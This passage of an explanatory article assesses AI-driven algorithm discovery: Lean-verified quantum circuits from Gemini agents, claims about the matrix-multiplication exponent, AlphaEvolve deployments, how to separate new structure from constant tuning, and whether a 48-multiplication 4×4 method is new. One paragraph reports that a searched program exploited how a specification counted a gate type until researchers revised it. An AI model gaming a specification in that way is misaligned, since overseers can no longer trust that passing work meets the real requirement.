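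That result on equal circles proves much more than a validity check does. Verifying one packing proves that the best possible sum is at least as large as that packing's sum, but not that the packing is the best. The symmetric record may have been valid, but a better packing later replaced it.

### What the Gemini agents proved

Most of Shirobokov and colleagues' quantum programs need hundreds or thousands of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. These programs are too large to test by running them, so their scores had to come from proofs.

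For each task, researchers wrote a file in Lean with two theorems, one about the program's correctness and one about its resource use. They left the program, the claimed resource use and both proofs blank, and teams of Gemini 4 agents filled them in. A separate checker replayed each submission in a clean environment. It rejected any submission that changed a theorem or definition or relied on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

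In four of the five tasks, the score to minimize was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. Logical qubits are reliable qubits built from many error-prone physical ones, and T gates are operations that use especially large amounts of a quantum computer's resources.

| Program | Logical qubits | T gates | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | 245 → 100 | 440,576 → 3,698 | Over 290× |
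| Fusion simulation, average run | 5,650 → 4,338 | 9.6 × 10¹¹ → 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry simulation | 6,198 → 6,033 | 8.0 × 10¹¹ → 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 8.2× |
| Energies of a drug-metabolising enzyme | 481 → 333 | 2.3 × 10⁹ → 1.3 × 10⁹ | 2.5× |

The fusion program simulates a fast alpha particle passing through hydrogen fuel, to work out how quickly the fuel absorbs its energy. The model has 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. If the particles start in state ψ and the circuit's helper qubits start at 0, the theorem requires that

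‖W(ψ ⊗ 0) − e^(iφ)(e^(−iHt)ψ) ⊗ 0‖ ≤ 0.01.

Here W is the effect of the circuit, H describes the energy of the particles, t is the simulated time, and φ is a phase with no physical effect. The circuit must end within 0.01 of the exact result and return its helper qubits to 0. The agents proved this for any positions of the protons, for ten values of t, and for every ψ that changes sign when two electrons of the same spin swap places, as it always does for real electrons.

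The condition made most of the saving possible. The agents also proved that it limits each point of the simulation's grid to at most two electrons. For n electrons on a point, the short-range interaction requires a factor of 1 − n, up to a constant. The new circuit produces cos(πn/2) instead, which equals 1 − n for n = 0, 1 and 2 but is wrong for larger n. Larger values never occur in an allowed state, and handling them correctly would have taken much more computation. The final program takes 12.8 times fewer steps than the published one, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates.

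### The other half of each ratio

Lean checked the costs of the new programs but not those of the baselines. For the fusion simulation, Shirobokov and colleagues calculated the baseline from a table and a formula in an earlier paper. The 11.8 figure therefore comes from comparing a proved upper limit on the new program's cost with an estimate of the baseline's cost.

The estimates for the two chemistry programs seem careful. For the enzyme, the researchers added recent improvements to the published method before comparing it with their own program, which roughly halved the resources the published method needed. Without these improvements, their program would have appeared to reduce the resources needed by a factor of about 5 instead of 2.5. For photochemistry, they also lowered the baseline's resource estimate, using a later result by two of the baseline method's inventors.

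The 290-fold gain for arcsine is harder to interpret. The comparison favours the 2018 baseline in some respects, because Shirobokov and colleagues left some parts out of its resource count and its error is about eight times the limit set for the new program. But they also mention a newer circuit for one of the baseline's most resource-intensive steps. This circuit could cut the baseline's resource count by up to a factor of three, which would reduce the gain to a little under 100-fold.

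Proof also contributed little of that gain. Ordinary testing guided most of the search. The agents began with a restricted set of gates that an ordinary computer can simulate, so they could test each circuit in seconds. According to the paper's appendix, this stage reduced the cost from at least 108 million to 498,168, a factor of 217. Working with Lean then cut it to 369,800, a further factor of 1.35. The main text credits the tests with slightly more. The proof covers every allowed input, and it let the agents use gates that are hard to simulate.

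### What a formal statement can leave out

A proof establishes a theorem, but people still have to decide whether the theorem describes what they need. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) points out that a formal claim depends on how its definitions treat inputs, operations and units of resource use. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which formalises quantum attacks on encryption, the authors compared each checked statement with its original source, because Lean can't make that comparison.

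Proving a theorem about a program is not useful if the theorem states the wrong requirement. The enzyme program estimates the energies of molecular states. If the specification had covered only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could have passed by returning a stored number. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore required one circuit to work for every state in a range of energies. They also revised a specification after finding that a program could exploit how the specification counted one type of gate. The external checker could not have detected this, because the programs satisfied the theorem as written.

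Even a well-chosen theorem may not answer the practical question. The enzyme's behaviour depends on several closely spaced energy states, and a chemist could run the verified program perfectly and still not know which of two of them is lower. The specification allows an error of 1 millihartree (a unit of energy), which matches earlier estimates but is too large to separate those two states. The simplified model also omits effects larger than the gap between them.

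The photochemistry program has a different gap. It needs 3,326,848 rotations, and the proof shows that suitable ones exist but does not list them. Researchers know how to calculate them, but nobody has done so for a program this large. The baseline has the same gap, so the comparison is fair, but the result is not yet a program that someone could load onto a machine.

None of the three simulation theorems accounts for preparation of the starting state, error correction, the movement of data between qubits or the physical layout of the machine, and they do not count some gates. The fusion and photochemistry theorems also leave out the final readout. These omissions affect the size of the gain more than the ranking. Each new simulation uses fewer qubits and fewer T gates than its baseline, so it ranks higher however one weighs the two, but the size of its advantage depends on the weighting.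 On hardware where other resources matter more, even the ranking is uncertain.

Quantum computers able to run the fusion program are also a long way off. Researchers expect early error-corrected machines to perform about a million operations, but an average run of the program needs over 100 billion T gates, and the full calculation takes 500 runs.

The proof is still a large improvement on a set of tests, because people can review one specification before the search begins instead of every program the search produces. But they have to review the specification from the point of view of someone who will use the result, as well as check the mathematics.

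### Why timings cannot establish scaling

A proof can also establish how an algorithm's cost grows with the size of the problem, which no finite set of timings can do. Suppose two programs take

100n² and 100n² + 0.001n³

operations on a problem of size n. If someone times both up to n = 1,000, the difference is at most 1%, which is easy to lose in the noise. At n = 1,000,000, the second program takes 11 times as long.

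Even perfect timings are good evidence only about the sizes tested and reasonable evidence about nearby ones. Extending them further requires an assumption about how the program behaves. For any list of tested sizes n₁, …, nₖ, the expression (n − n₁)² × … × (n − nₖ)² is zero at every one of them and grows rapidly beyond them, so adding it to a running time would change none of the measurements.

A proof can establish an algorithm's operation count from its steps, without running it. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices computes n² entries, each with n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so it takes n²(2n − 1) operations for every n.

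The Gemini agents also proved a result about scaling. Their fifth task was to search a list with a quantum computer that can make several queries at once. To find all the marked items, their programs need up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods. This holds for all sufficiently large lists, but the proof doesn't give a minimum size, and the comparison counts only rounds of queries, not other computation.

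### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In November 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is exactly 9/4. This exponent is the smallest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can approach when n is large. The schoolbook method gives 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had reached about 2.371. Maier (2026) outlines the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* and describes how much of it the Lean version covers.

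This was not a fixed-score search. Scoring candidate programs could at best have produced the upper bound, because a working method shows that ω is no larger than that method's exponent. The lower bound applies to all possible methods, including ones nobody has written, and the proof shows that a better method would lead to a contradiction.

Mathematicians have re-proved the upper bound in several ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents an explicit algorithm. The Lean theorem covers only the exponent, for programs that add, subtract and multiply. OpenAI's manuscript also allows division and gives a lower bound for each particular n. Maier notes that division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions leaves it unchanged over infinite number systems.

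A better exponent doesn't always mean faster code, because the exponent ignores constant factors. Suppose a hypothetical method takes 1,000,000 × n^2.25 operations. It beats the schoolbook method, which takes roughly 2n³, only when n^0.75 is more than 500,000, so the matrices would need about 40 million rows. Storing one of them at 4 bytes per entry would take over 6 million gigabytes. The operation count also leaves out the time a computer spends moving numbers in and out of memory. Maier concludes that the theorem will not change practical computing.

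### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

Matrix multiplication can also be made faster in practice without changing the exponent. AlphaEvolve found better ways to split large multiplications into smaller pieces, which made a routine used by Gemini 23% faster than it was with rules designed by Google's experts. According to Novikov and colleagues, this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These two figures are at least consistent with each other. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so to save 1% overall, it must have taken up about 5% of the training time. That share is plausible, but an outsider would need Google's records of a training run to confirm it.

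The largest claimed saving comes from a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, and Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The announcement gives no margin of error and doesn't describe the comparison used to calculate the average.

That comparison matters because recovered capacity is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the old rule. Demand for computing changes all the time, so a before-and-after comparison could easily be wrong by more than 0.7%. It would be better to run the old and new rules at the same time on randomly chosen groups of machines. If the weekly difference between two such groups typically varied by 3 percentage points, about 225 independent pairs of group-weeks, which Google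 has enough machines to run, would reduce the standard error to 0.2 points.

Outsiders cannot check the 0.7% saving. If they had the code, they could run the rule on public records of data-centre workloads and see whether it fits jobs onto machines better than other rules. This would test the rule but not the saving, which depends on Google's jobs and machines. Google's long use of the rule is modest evidence that it works, since a company has little reason to keep a scheduler that wastes capacity. But Google also values the rule for being easy to read and debug, so it might have kept it even if the saving were smaller.

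### Later deployments

By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues had listed many more uses of AlphaEvolve. A model for correcting DNA sequencing errors led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. Another, which plans the flow of electricity through a grid, found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. AlphaEvolve also proposed quantum circuits for Google's Willow processor with a tenth of the error of earlier circuits.

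These are comparisons with earlier versions, and the announcement doesn't describe a controlled trial for any of them. Some of the claims are easier to check independently than others. Anyone with the model and the test cases could count how many of the proposed power flows satisfy the grid's constraints. For DNA, laboratories can check results against reference samples whose sequences are already well established. A senior director at the sequencing company PacBio says the new version is meaningfully more accurate, which is useful confirmation from a user, although PacBio is also a partner in the work.

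A speed-up is harder to judge without knowing whether quality changed. The software company Schrödinger reports a roughly fourfold speed-up for neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, says these networks are meant to avoid the usual choice between fast but imprecise formulas and accurate but slow quantum calculations. A faster network is therefore an improvement only if it stays accurate, and the announcement does not give its accuracy.

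FM Logistic's routes, which the company says are 10.4% better, save over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes came to about 144,000 kilometres a year, or roughly 400 a day, so the saving is meaningful but the operation is fairly small. The company could test the improvement cheaply by giving the old and new planners the same orders each day and comparing the planned distances. It would also need to record the distance actually driven, because drivers may have to depart from the shorter plan and lose the saving.

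## Separating new structure from parameter tuning

A program can pass every check described so far even if the only new thing in it is better parameter values. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded an OpenEvolve run on the Heilbronn problem in which one edit raised the score by 0.0153 by changing a single constant, the rate at which a random search settles down. The gain was real, but an ordinary tuning tool could have found it without a language model.

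To tell the two kinds of gain apart, write a program as p = s(θ), where θ is a list of numeric constants and s, the structure, is everything else. If f is the score function, the tuning ceiling of s is

T(s) = max over θ of f(s(θ)),

the best score that anyone could reach by adjusting the constants alone. If the search's final program scores f_final, the tuning gap is f_final − T(s). A positive gap means that tuning s could not have produced the result. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning would have been enough.

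Nobody can try every θ, so in practice T(s) is estimated as the best score that a tuning tool finds in a limited number of tries. Apart from noise, any error makes this estimate too low. Too little tuning therefore makes the gap look bigger and the search seem to have found more new structure than it did.

### Identical behaviour, different ceilings

The ceiling also depends on which constants a program exposes. Gradient descent, for example, looks for the lowest point of a function by stepping downhill. Suppose a program applies it to (x² + 9y²)/2, which is lowest at (0, 0), starting from (1, 1) and taking two steps. A step of size η changes x to (1 − η)x and y to (1 − 9η)y. The score is the larger of |x| and |y| after the second step, and lower is better.

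Program A has one constant, a step size that it uses twice. Program B has a separate constant for each step. With every step size set to 0.1, both programs end at (0.81, 0.01) and score 0.81.

A's best score is 0.64, at η = 0.2, because a smaller step leaves more of x and a larger one overshoots in y. B can reach 0 by taking a step of 1, which removes x, and then a step of 1/9, which removes y.

Suppose a search finds another program that scores 0.30. It looks like a structural discovery against A's ceiling, which it beats by 0.34, but like something tuning could have beaten against B's, which it misses by 0.30. Yet A and B did the same thing before anyone tuned them, so a published ceiling needs to come with the list of constants and the range allowed for each. Pelleriti and colleagues point out that this also complicates comparisons between search systems, since two systems with similar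 programs can get different headline scores just because one exposes more useful constants.

The line between structure and constants is a choice, because a constant that can be 0 or 1 may switch a whole algorithm on or off. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a language model chooses which parts of a training script to treat as tunable, and it adds or reshapes those dimensions when progress stalls. A part of the script that was structure at the start of a run can therefore be a tunable constant by the end.

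### What the edits changed in 121 runs

Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of four search systems and rescored the ALE-Bench programs on private tests. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and the ten ALE-Bench problems, and used five language models. DeepSeek's chat model, one of the five, also sorted every edit into one or more of nine types.

| Edit type | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
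| Constant tuning | Change the cooling rate of a random search |
| Local refinement | Add a boundary bonus to an existing scoring formula |
| Architectural change | Replace a scan over many graph sizes with a formula that picks one |
| Composition | Add a swap move to an existing search |
| Efficiency | Replace a full sort with a partial one that finds the same top entries |
| Bug fix | Check whether a helper function failed before using its result |
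| Pruning | Delete a final phase of random shaking |
| Refactor | Move a definition above the code that uses it |
| External dependency | Import the numerical libraries JAX and Optax |

Constant tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds ratio was 3.58 for adding or removing dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency changes and 1.55 for architectural changes. For example, if 20% of other edits raised the score, these ratios would mean that about 47% of dependency edits, 29% of efficiency edits and 28% of architectural edits did.

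The figure for dependencies is the shakiest. It comes from only 104 edits, and it is also the one type for which Pelleriti and colleagues report that the model's labels failed their check against a person's. (Overall, one of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched exactly on 74.5% of them.)

An edit's gain also depends on how bad the program was before. The import of JAX and Optax, the paper's best example of a new dependency, raised the score by 0.991, but the earlier program was three lines long and had a placeholder comment where the original code was meant to be pasted. Almost any working program would have produced a large gain. Similarly, moving a definition gained 9,248 points on an ALE-Bench problem without changing the algorithm, most likely because the earlier version didn't compile.

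Tuning constants was worthwhile. It was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general, and 1.27 times as common among the ancestors of the final winners. About two-thirds of all edits had more than one label, often tuning combined with something else, so these counts can't be used to divide the total gain among the nine types.

Some of the tuning reversed earlier changes. In the median run, about 30% of added lines restored code that the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. In one Heilbronn run, a cooling rate of 0.99992 was replaced by 0.99988, then restored, removed and restored again. The paper's main text describes all of these lines as exact copies, but according to its appendix the 30% also includes lines whose numbers had changed and edits to comments or spacing. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs.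 Part of that rise is automatic, because as a run continues there are more deleted lines for a new line to match.

The amount of parameter tuning depends a good deal on how the model writes its edits. On one ALE-Bench problem, 20% of the code lines that DeepSeek's reasoning model changed were old lines with new numbers. When the same model had to rewrite the whole program each time instead of editing parts of it, the share was 2%.

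Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs could be repeated, using 36 programs that had set a new best score. They sent the saved prompt behind each one to a language model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original, and they reached a median of 76% of its score. They conclude that repeating the prompt broadly reproduces the gain without reproducing the program.

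I would not go that far on this evidence, since the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the gain.

 76% of the record for 26 circles would be about 2.00, far below the 2.541 of a plain grid with one tiny extra circle. When a breakthrough is small, a reply that returns the old program unchanged can score well over 90%. In one of the cases the paper describes, the replies did go back to the parent program, and they still reached 96%. A better measure would be

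(replayed score − parent's score) / (original score − parent's score),

which is 0 for a reply that gains nothing and 1 for one that repeats the whole breakthrough.

### Tuning one program from the middle of a run

The same researchers estimated tuning ceilings for 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. A language model read each program once and chose up to eight constants, with a range for each. A tuning tool then tested 24 settings, choosing 8 at random and 16 by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to decide what to try next.

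Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. The best score a program can reach through tuning can't be below its original score, because the original constants are always an option. The six losses therefore show that an estimate from 24 tries can be too low.

For 15 of the programs, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the tuned score with the best score of the entire run. The tuned score matched or beat the run's best 13 times, by a median of 0.025. In one Heilbronn run, the search finished at 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning an intermediate program from that run gave 0.886.

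The researchers conclude that, on mathematical problems, tuning could largely replace the late iterations of a search. This does not show that evolutionary search is mostly a compute-intensive way of tuning constants, because a program from the middle of a run already contains the structure that the search has found. Suppose a search replaces a grid of circles with a numerical optimiser at iteration 40, then spends 60 iterations adjusting tolerances. Tuning the program from iteration 40 might well beat the final one, but no amount of tuning would have turned the grid into an optimiser. To support the broader claim, the researchers would have had to tune the starting programs.

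Fifteen programs is also a small sample. The tuned constants could include the numbers of iterations and restarts, with suggested ranges reaching five or ten times the original value, so some of the tuned programs may have won by running longer within the time limit.

Still, the result is a good reason to separate finding a structure from tuning its constants during a search. Otherwise, a promising new structure with poor constants can lose to an old one with good constants and be discarded. van Stein, Vermetten and Bäck (2024), in *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics*, had noticed that many language model calls go to adjusting numbers. In their system, the model proposes an algorithm along with ranges for its constants, and a standard tuner sets the constants before the algorithm is scored. The system in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless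 Communications Algorithms* (2026) likewise has each program declare its tunable constants and can tune them afterwards. Tuning requires more evaluations per candidate, and if the scores are noisy, it also adds some selection bias to each tuned score.

### Code editing against standard tuning tools

Autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy, gives a language model a script that trains a small language model for five minutes. The first model can rewrite anything in the script, including the architecture and the optimiser. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with tools that can change only 14 constants, which they extracted automatically from the script.

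One of the tools, TPE, estimates where good settings tend to lie and samples from there. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that scored well. Centaur, the researchers' own method, is CMA-ES with a language model that can override about 30% of its proposals. Every method had 24 hours of training time and three runs. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

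| Method | What it can change | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 constants | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 constants | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 constants | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 constants | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 constants | 0.9739 |

Code editing with Opus 4.6 ties with TPE, although Ferreira and colleagues write that it still falls short. The difference is 0.0002, with three runs each and standard deviations across runs of 0.0027 and 0.0019. Centaur's result is more informative because it shows that tuning the 14 constants can reach about 0.9739 or better, which free editing did not reach on average. The tuning gap on this task is therefore negative, at least for models from early 2026.

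Chi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that autoresearch's edits behave like a search over constants. The scores can't establish that, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. One comparison in the table is evidence against it. Qwen gained almost nothing and did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 constants, but it gained about 0.01 when it could edit the whole script. It probably found something useful outside the 14 constants, although the prompts also differed. Running TPE on the constants of the agent's final script would show whether its structure allows a better score after tuning than the original's.

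The 14 constants also include the number of layers and the pattern of short-range and long-range attention, both of which many researchers would call architecture. Counting these as tuning makes tuning look more powerful than it would if it covered only settings such as learning rates and batch sizes.

A structural change can also make a parameter change possible. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that found slow attention code in a training script and replaced it with a faster version. Later edits used the time saved to train on more text. The amount of text is a parameter, but raising it that far in the old script would have exceeded the time limit. There is no single way to divide the final gain between the faster code and the extra text, because the extra text depended on the faster code.

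Ning and colleagues count 157 of the 1,197 experiments submitted across three training tasks, or 13.1%, as architecture changes. They call this a lower bound on non-numeric edits, since agents with other specialities also rewrote code. The count includes crashes and failed ideas, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from architecture changes.

### Changing how a model learns

Chi and colleagues classified the changes in the AI4AI-Bench submissions differently. They had a language model read each submission and label what it changed. The labels separate changes to how a run goes (its length, hyperparameters, which saved model to keep, and how many weights to train) from changes to how the trained model learns (the loss, supervision, update rule and data).

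Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, the 122 that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226 and the 141 that left it unchanged averaged 0.126, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1. The difference is 0.100, with a standard error of 0.022. Nearly half of it comes from Sokoban, where imitation learning produced perfect scores. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

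This is a correlation, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. Stronger systems altered the learning procedure more often, and they may also have written better code in general. The share of submissions that altered the procedure rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest. The difference holds within four of the five models analyzed, so the choice of model is less likely to explain all of it. But reasoning effort and task also vary within each model. It would be fairer to compare submissions on the same task from the same model at the same setting, but the benchmark doesn't have the repeated attempts this would require.

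The two kinds of change also overlap heavily. Of the 263 submissions, 253 changed how long training runs or how often it saves. Only 141 submissions left learning alone, so at least 112 of the 122 that altered learning also changed the run length or how often it saves. Longer runs could account for part of their lead. Unlike Pelleriti and colleagues, Chi and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

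In some cases, the new structure almost certainly mattered. The original pruning method removes weights in one pass and stops, leaving a perplexity of 53.4. One submission added two stages of training after the pruning and lowered perplexity to just over 13. The original code has no constant that controls a training stage, so tuning its constants could not have added these stages.

### Ablations that separate the two

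An ablation removes or restores one part of a program and measures the score again. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026) reports ablations of programs that ShinkaEvolve found for least squares, the standard problem of fitting a linear relationship to data. The starting program compresses a large table of numbers into a small random summary, called a sketch, and uses the sketch to speed up a solver that improves its answer step by step.

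On tables with 30,000 rows and 2,000 columns, one evolved program was about 1.57 times as fast as the best existing method. Most of the gain came from a structural change, building the sketch from a random sample of the table's own rows. The starting program's answers were over a thousand times more accurate than the task required, so the new program could have gained speed just by stopping earlier, but in the ablation the looser stopping threshold gave a speed-up of only 1.12 times. A smaller sketch and some code optimisation supplied the rest of the gain.

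Ablation can also show that an impressive idea did not improve performance. For another table size, the search produced a new, mathematically sound stopping rule, but the rule did not make the program faster.

Pirazzini and Lange also tested tuning. They gave TPE a broad menu of options that included different kinds of sketch and solver as well as numerical settings. Over ten runs each, the evolved programs were on average 5% faster than the tuned ones. With a narrower menu from earlier research, TPE did not beat the existing method. The broad menu included row sampling, the main change that the evolutionary search had found, so TPE could select much of the structure from the menu. Someone without the same expertise might have left row sampling out.

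The evolved program wasn't fully tuned either, and adjusting three of its constants sped it up by a further factor of 1.11. This matters for the tuning gap, which compares a tuned old structure with a new one that may be badly tuned. Suppose the four possible versions score as follows, where higher is better.

| | Constants as found | Constants tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Old structure | 60 | 68 |
| New structure | 70 | 75 |

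With both versions tuned, the new structure is better by T(s_new) − T(s_old) = 7 points, even though the search's gain of 10 and the tuning gap of 2 suggest that structure hardly mattered. The 7-point difference is the better measure of the structure's value, provided that both structures get the same tuner, the same number of evaluations and equally generous parameter ranges. For noisy scores or sampled problems, the final comparison should use fresh measurements on held-out problems.

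If the new structure wins, the next step is to restore its old parts one at a time, retuning after each change. Without retuning, an ablation can exaggerate the value of a part, because the other constants were chosen to work with it. If the effects of two changes might depend on each other, as with the faster attention code and the extra training text, the experiment needs to cover all four combinations of with and without each change.

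For an AI4AI-Bench submission that changed both the loss and the length of training, this would mean restoring the original loss, keeping the new length, retuning and training again. At up to 12 hours per run, 24 evaluations of each version would take up to 288 GPU-hours, not counting repeats to measure the noise. The circle-packing and Heilbronn programs take far less compute to run, so there is little excuse for publishing a score on those problems without the tuned score of the starting program.

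## When an improved algorithm counts as new

Tuning an old and a new program equally well can show that the new one has the better structure. It can't show that nobody had used that structure before. "New" can mean at least four things, and a program can be new in one way and old in another:

- New in the run: the program differs from the earlier candidates in the same search.
- New to the model: neither the prompt nor the language model's training data contained it.
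- New in the record: nobody had published it.
- New in idea: it works on a different principle from earlier methods.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a related distinction between ideas that are new to the mind that has them, which she called psychologically creative (P-creative), and ideas that nobody has had before, which she called historically creative (H-creative). A teenager's unaided proof of Pythagoras' theorem is P-creative but not H-creative, because the theorem was first proved about 2,500 years ago. "New to the model" corresponds to P-creativity, while "new in the record" only approximates H-creativity, since people have ideas that they never publish.

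"New in the run" is a weaker claim than either. A language model has already trained on a large share of the world's published code before a run begins, so the first genetic algorithm it writes is new in the run even though genetic algorithms are decades old.

ShinkaEvolve's filter against repetition tests only for the weakest kind of novelty, which is whether a program differs from those already in the archive. The system converts each proposed program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar programs have similar embeddings. If a proposal's embedding is too close to that of a program in the archive, a language model judges whether the two programs really differ, and the system drops the proposal if they don't. This avoids evaluating near-copies, but the filter would still accept a method copied from a textbook if the archive didn't already contain it.

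The filter could also reject a real change of method. Suppose a program packs items into bins by first fit, and an edit adds one line that sorts the items from largest to smallest beforehand. The code is almost identical, but in the worst case the program now uses about 22% more bins than the best possible packing, down from about 70% more.

Repetition holds searches back. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) reports that agents become anchored to their past attempts and make fewer and smaller edits as their history grows. Periodically deleting the history and restarting from the best candidate gave results up to 39% better than a single agent's and up to 15% better than parallel agents'. An agent that has forgotten its history may well propose something it has already tried, so whether a candidate is new within the run is useful for managing the search but is poor evidence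 of discovery.

### Four premises

Announcements of a new algorithm usually depend on an argument like this:

1. The program's score beats the best published figure.
2. That figure was the best anyone had reached.
3. The program works on a different idea from earlier ones.
4. The idea did not come from the prompt or the training data.

Therefore, the system has discovered a new algorithm.

Premise 1 can fail through luck, overfitting or an error in the scoring code. It can also fail because the two figures are not comparable, for instance if the new method assumes something that the old one did not.

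Premise 2 is hard to establish because published tables of records go out of date. A better result may be in another field's journals, in another language or under another name, and no one can prove that a literature search found everything.

When a record comes from tuning constants, premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 3 is false. In harder cases, deciding whether two programs share an idea usually takes judgement, although mathematicians have an exact test for one family of algorithms.

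Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, and even if a method isn't in the data, all its components may be. The prompt can also supply ideas, including an expert's unpublished ones, so a result could be new to the published record even though the model was given the idea behind it.

The first two premises are enough for the modest conclusion that a record-breaking mathematical object isn't a copy of a known one. People need the other two only to credit the system with a new idea. An idea can be new even if premise 1 is false, because the first version of a good method often performs worse than a polished version of an old one.

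### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, is a good test of the argument. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within each block product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for complex numbers, and Novikov and colleagues called it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

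Nobody disputes that the method works. It computes 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second. Every entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the products. If the matrices Oₜ, Pₜ and Qₜ hold the weights for product t, the method is correct exactly when

Σₜ Oₜ(i₁, j₁) Pₜ(j₂, k₁) Qₜ(k₂, i₂) = 1 if i₁ = i₂, j₁ = j₂ and k₁ = k₂, and 0 otherwise,

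with t running from 1 to 48. Each index runs from 1 to 4, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 equations, known as the Brent equations. A computer can check all of them exactly.

### A method from 1968 that also needs 48

Premise 2 is more interesting. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick for multiplying a row (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) by a column (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄):

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) + (a₃ + b₄)(a₄ + b₃) − a₁a₂ − a₃a₄ − b₁b₂ − b₃b₄.

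The right-hand side looks like more work, but a₁a₂ + a₃a₄ depends only on the row and can serve all four columns, and b₁b₂ + b₃b₄ can serve all four rows. The 16 entries of the answer need two products each, the four rows need two each, and so do the four columns:

16 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 48.

Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970, with a method that includes some divisions by 2. Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, removed the divisions. For an l × n matrix times an n × m matrix with n even, Rosowski's method needs

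n(lm + l + m − 1) / 2

multiplications, and for l = m = n = 4 that is 4 × 23 / 2 = 46.

Taken literally, the statement that two 4 × 4 complex matrices can be multiplied with 48 multiplications has been known to be true since 1968, and by 1970 the best known method needed only 46.

The two results are still different, because Winograd's trick works only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) produces the term b₂a₂, but the correct term is a₂b₂. These are equal for complex numbers but usually not for matrices. AlphaEvolve's method always keeps entries of the first matrix on the left, so it also works when each entry is itself a large matrix.

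This allows the method to call itself. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one can split each into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and multiply the blocks the same way, for six levels in all. The saving at one level is only one multiplication in 49, but over six levels it reaches 1 − (48/49)⁶, or about 12%. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.7925, compared with n^2.8074 for Strassen's method. Winograd's and Waksman's methods can't be repeated this way, since their identities fail when the entries are blocks.

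The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Rosowski also showed that some methods outside the usual form, with special properties, can be applied recursively, but doubted whether they can be compared with ordinary methods at all. Still, the distinction is sharp enough to show that the earlier commutative methods don't refute the claim that AlphaEvolve improved on Strassen's algorithm, as long as that claim is limited to methods that don't require the entries to commute. If the goal is only to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of numbers with as few multiplications as possible, Waksman's earlier method is better than AlphaEvolve's.

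### Kaporin's earlier scheme

A more serious challenge to premise 2 is that AlphaEvolve was not the first to get from 49 multiplications to 48. Igor Kaporin published a method with 48 in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's. Like AlphaEvolve's, it uses complex numbers and solves the Brent equations, so it doesn't rely on commuting entries. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention it as an earlier similar result in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025).

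It could still have found a different method, and this is where the exact test comes in. For any invertible matrices X, Y and Z of the right size,

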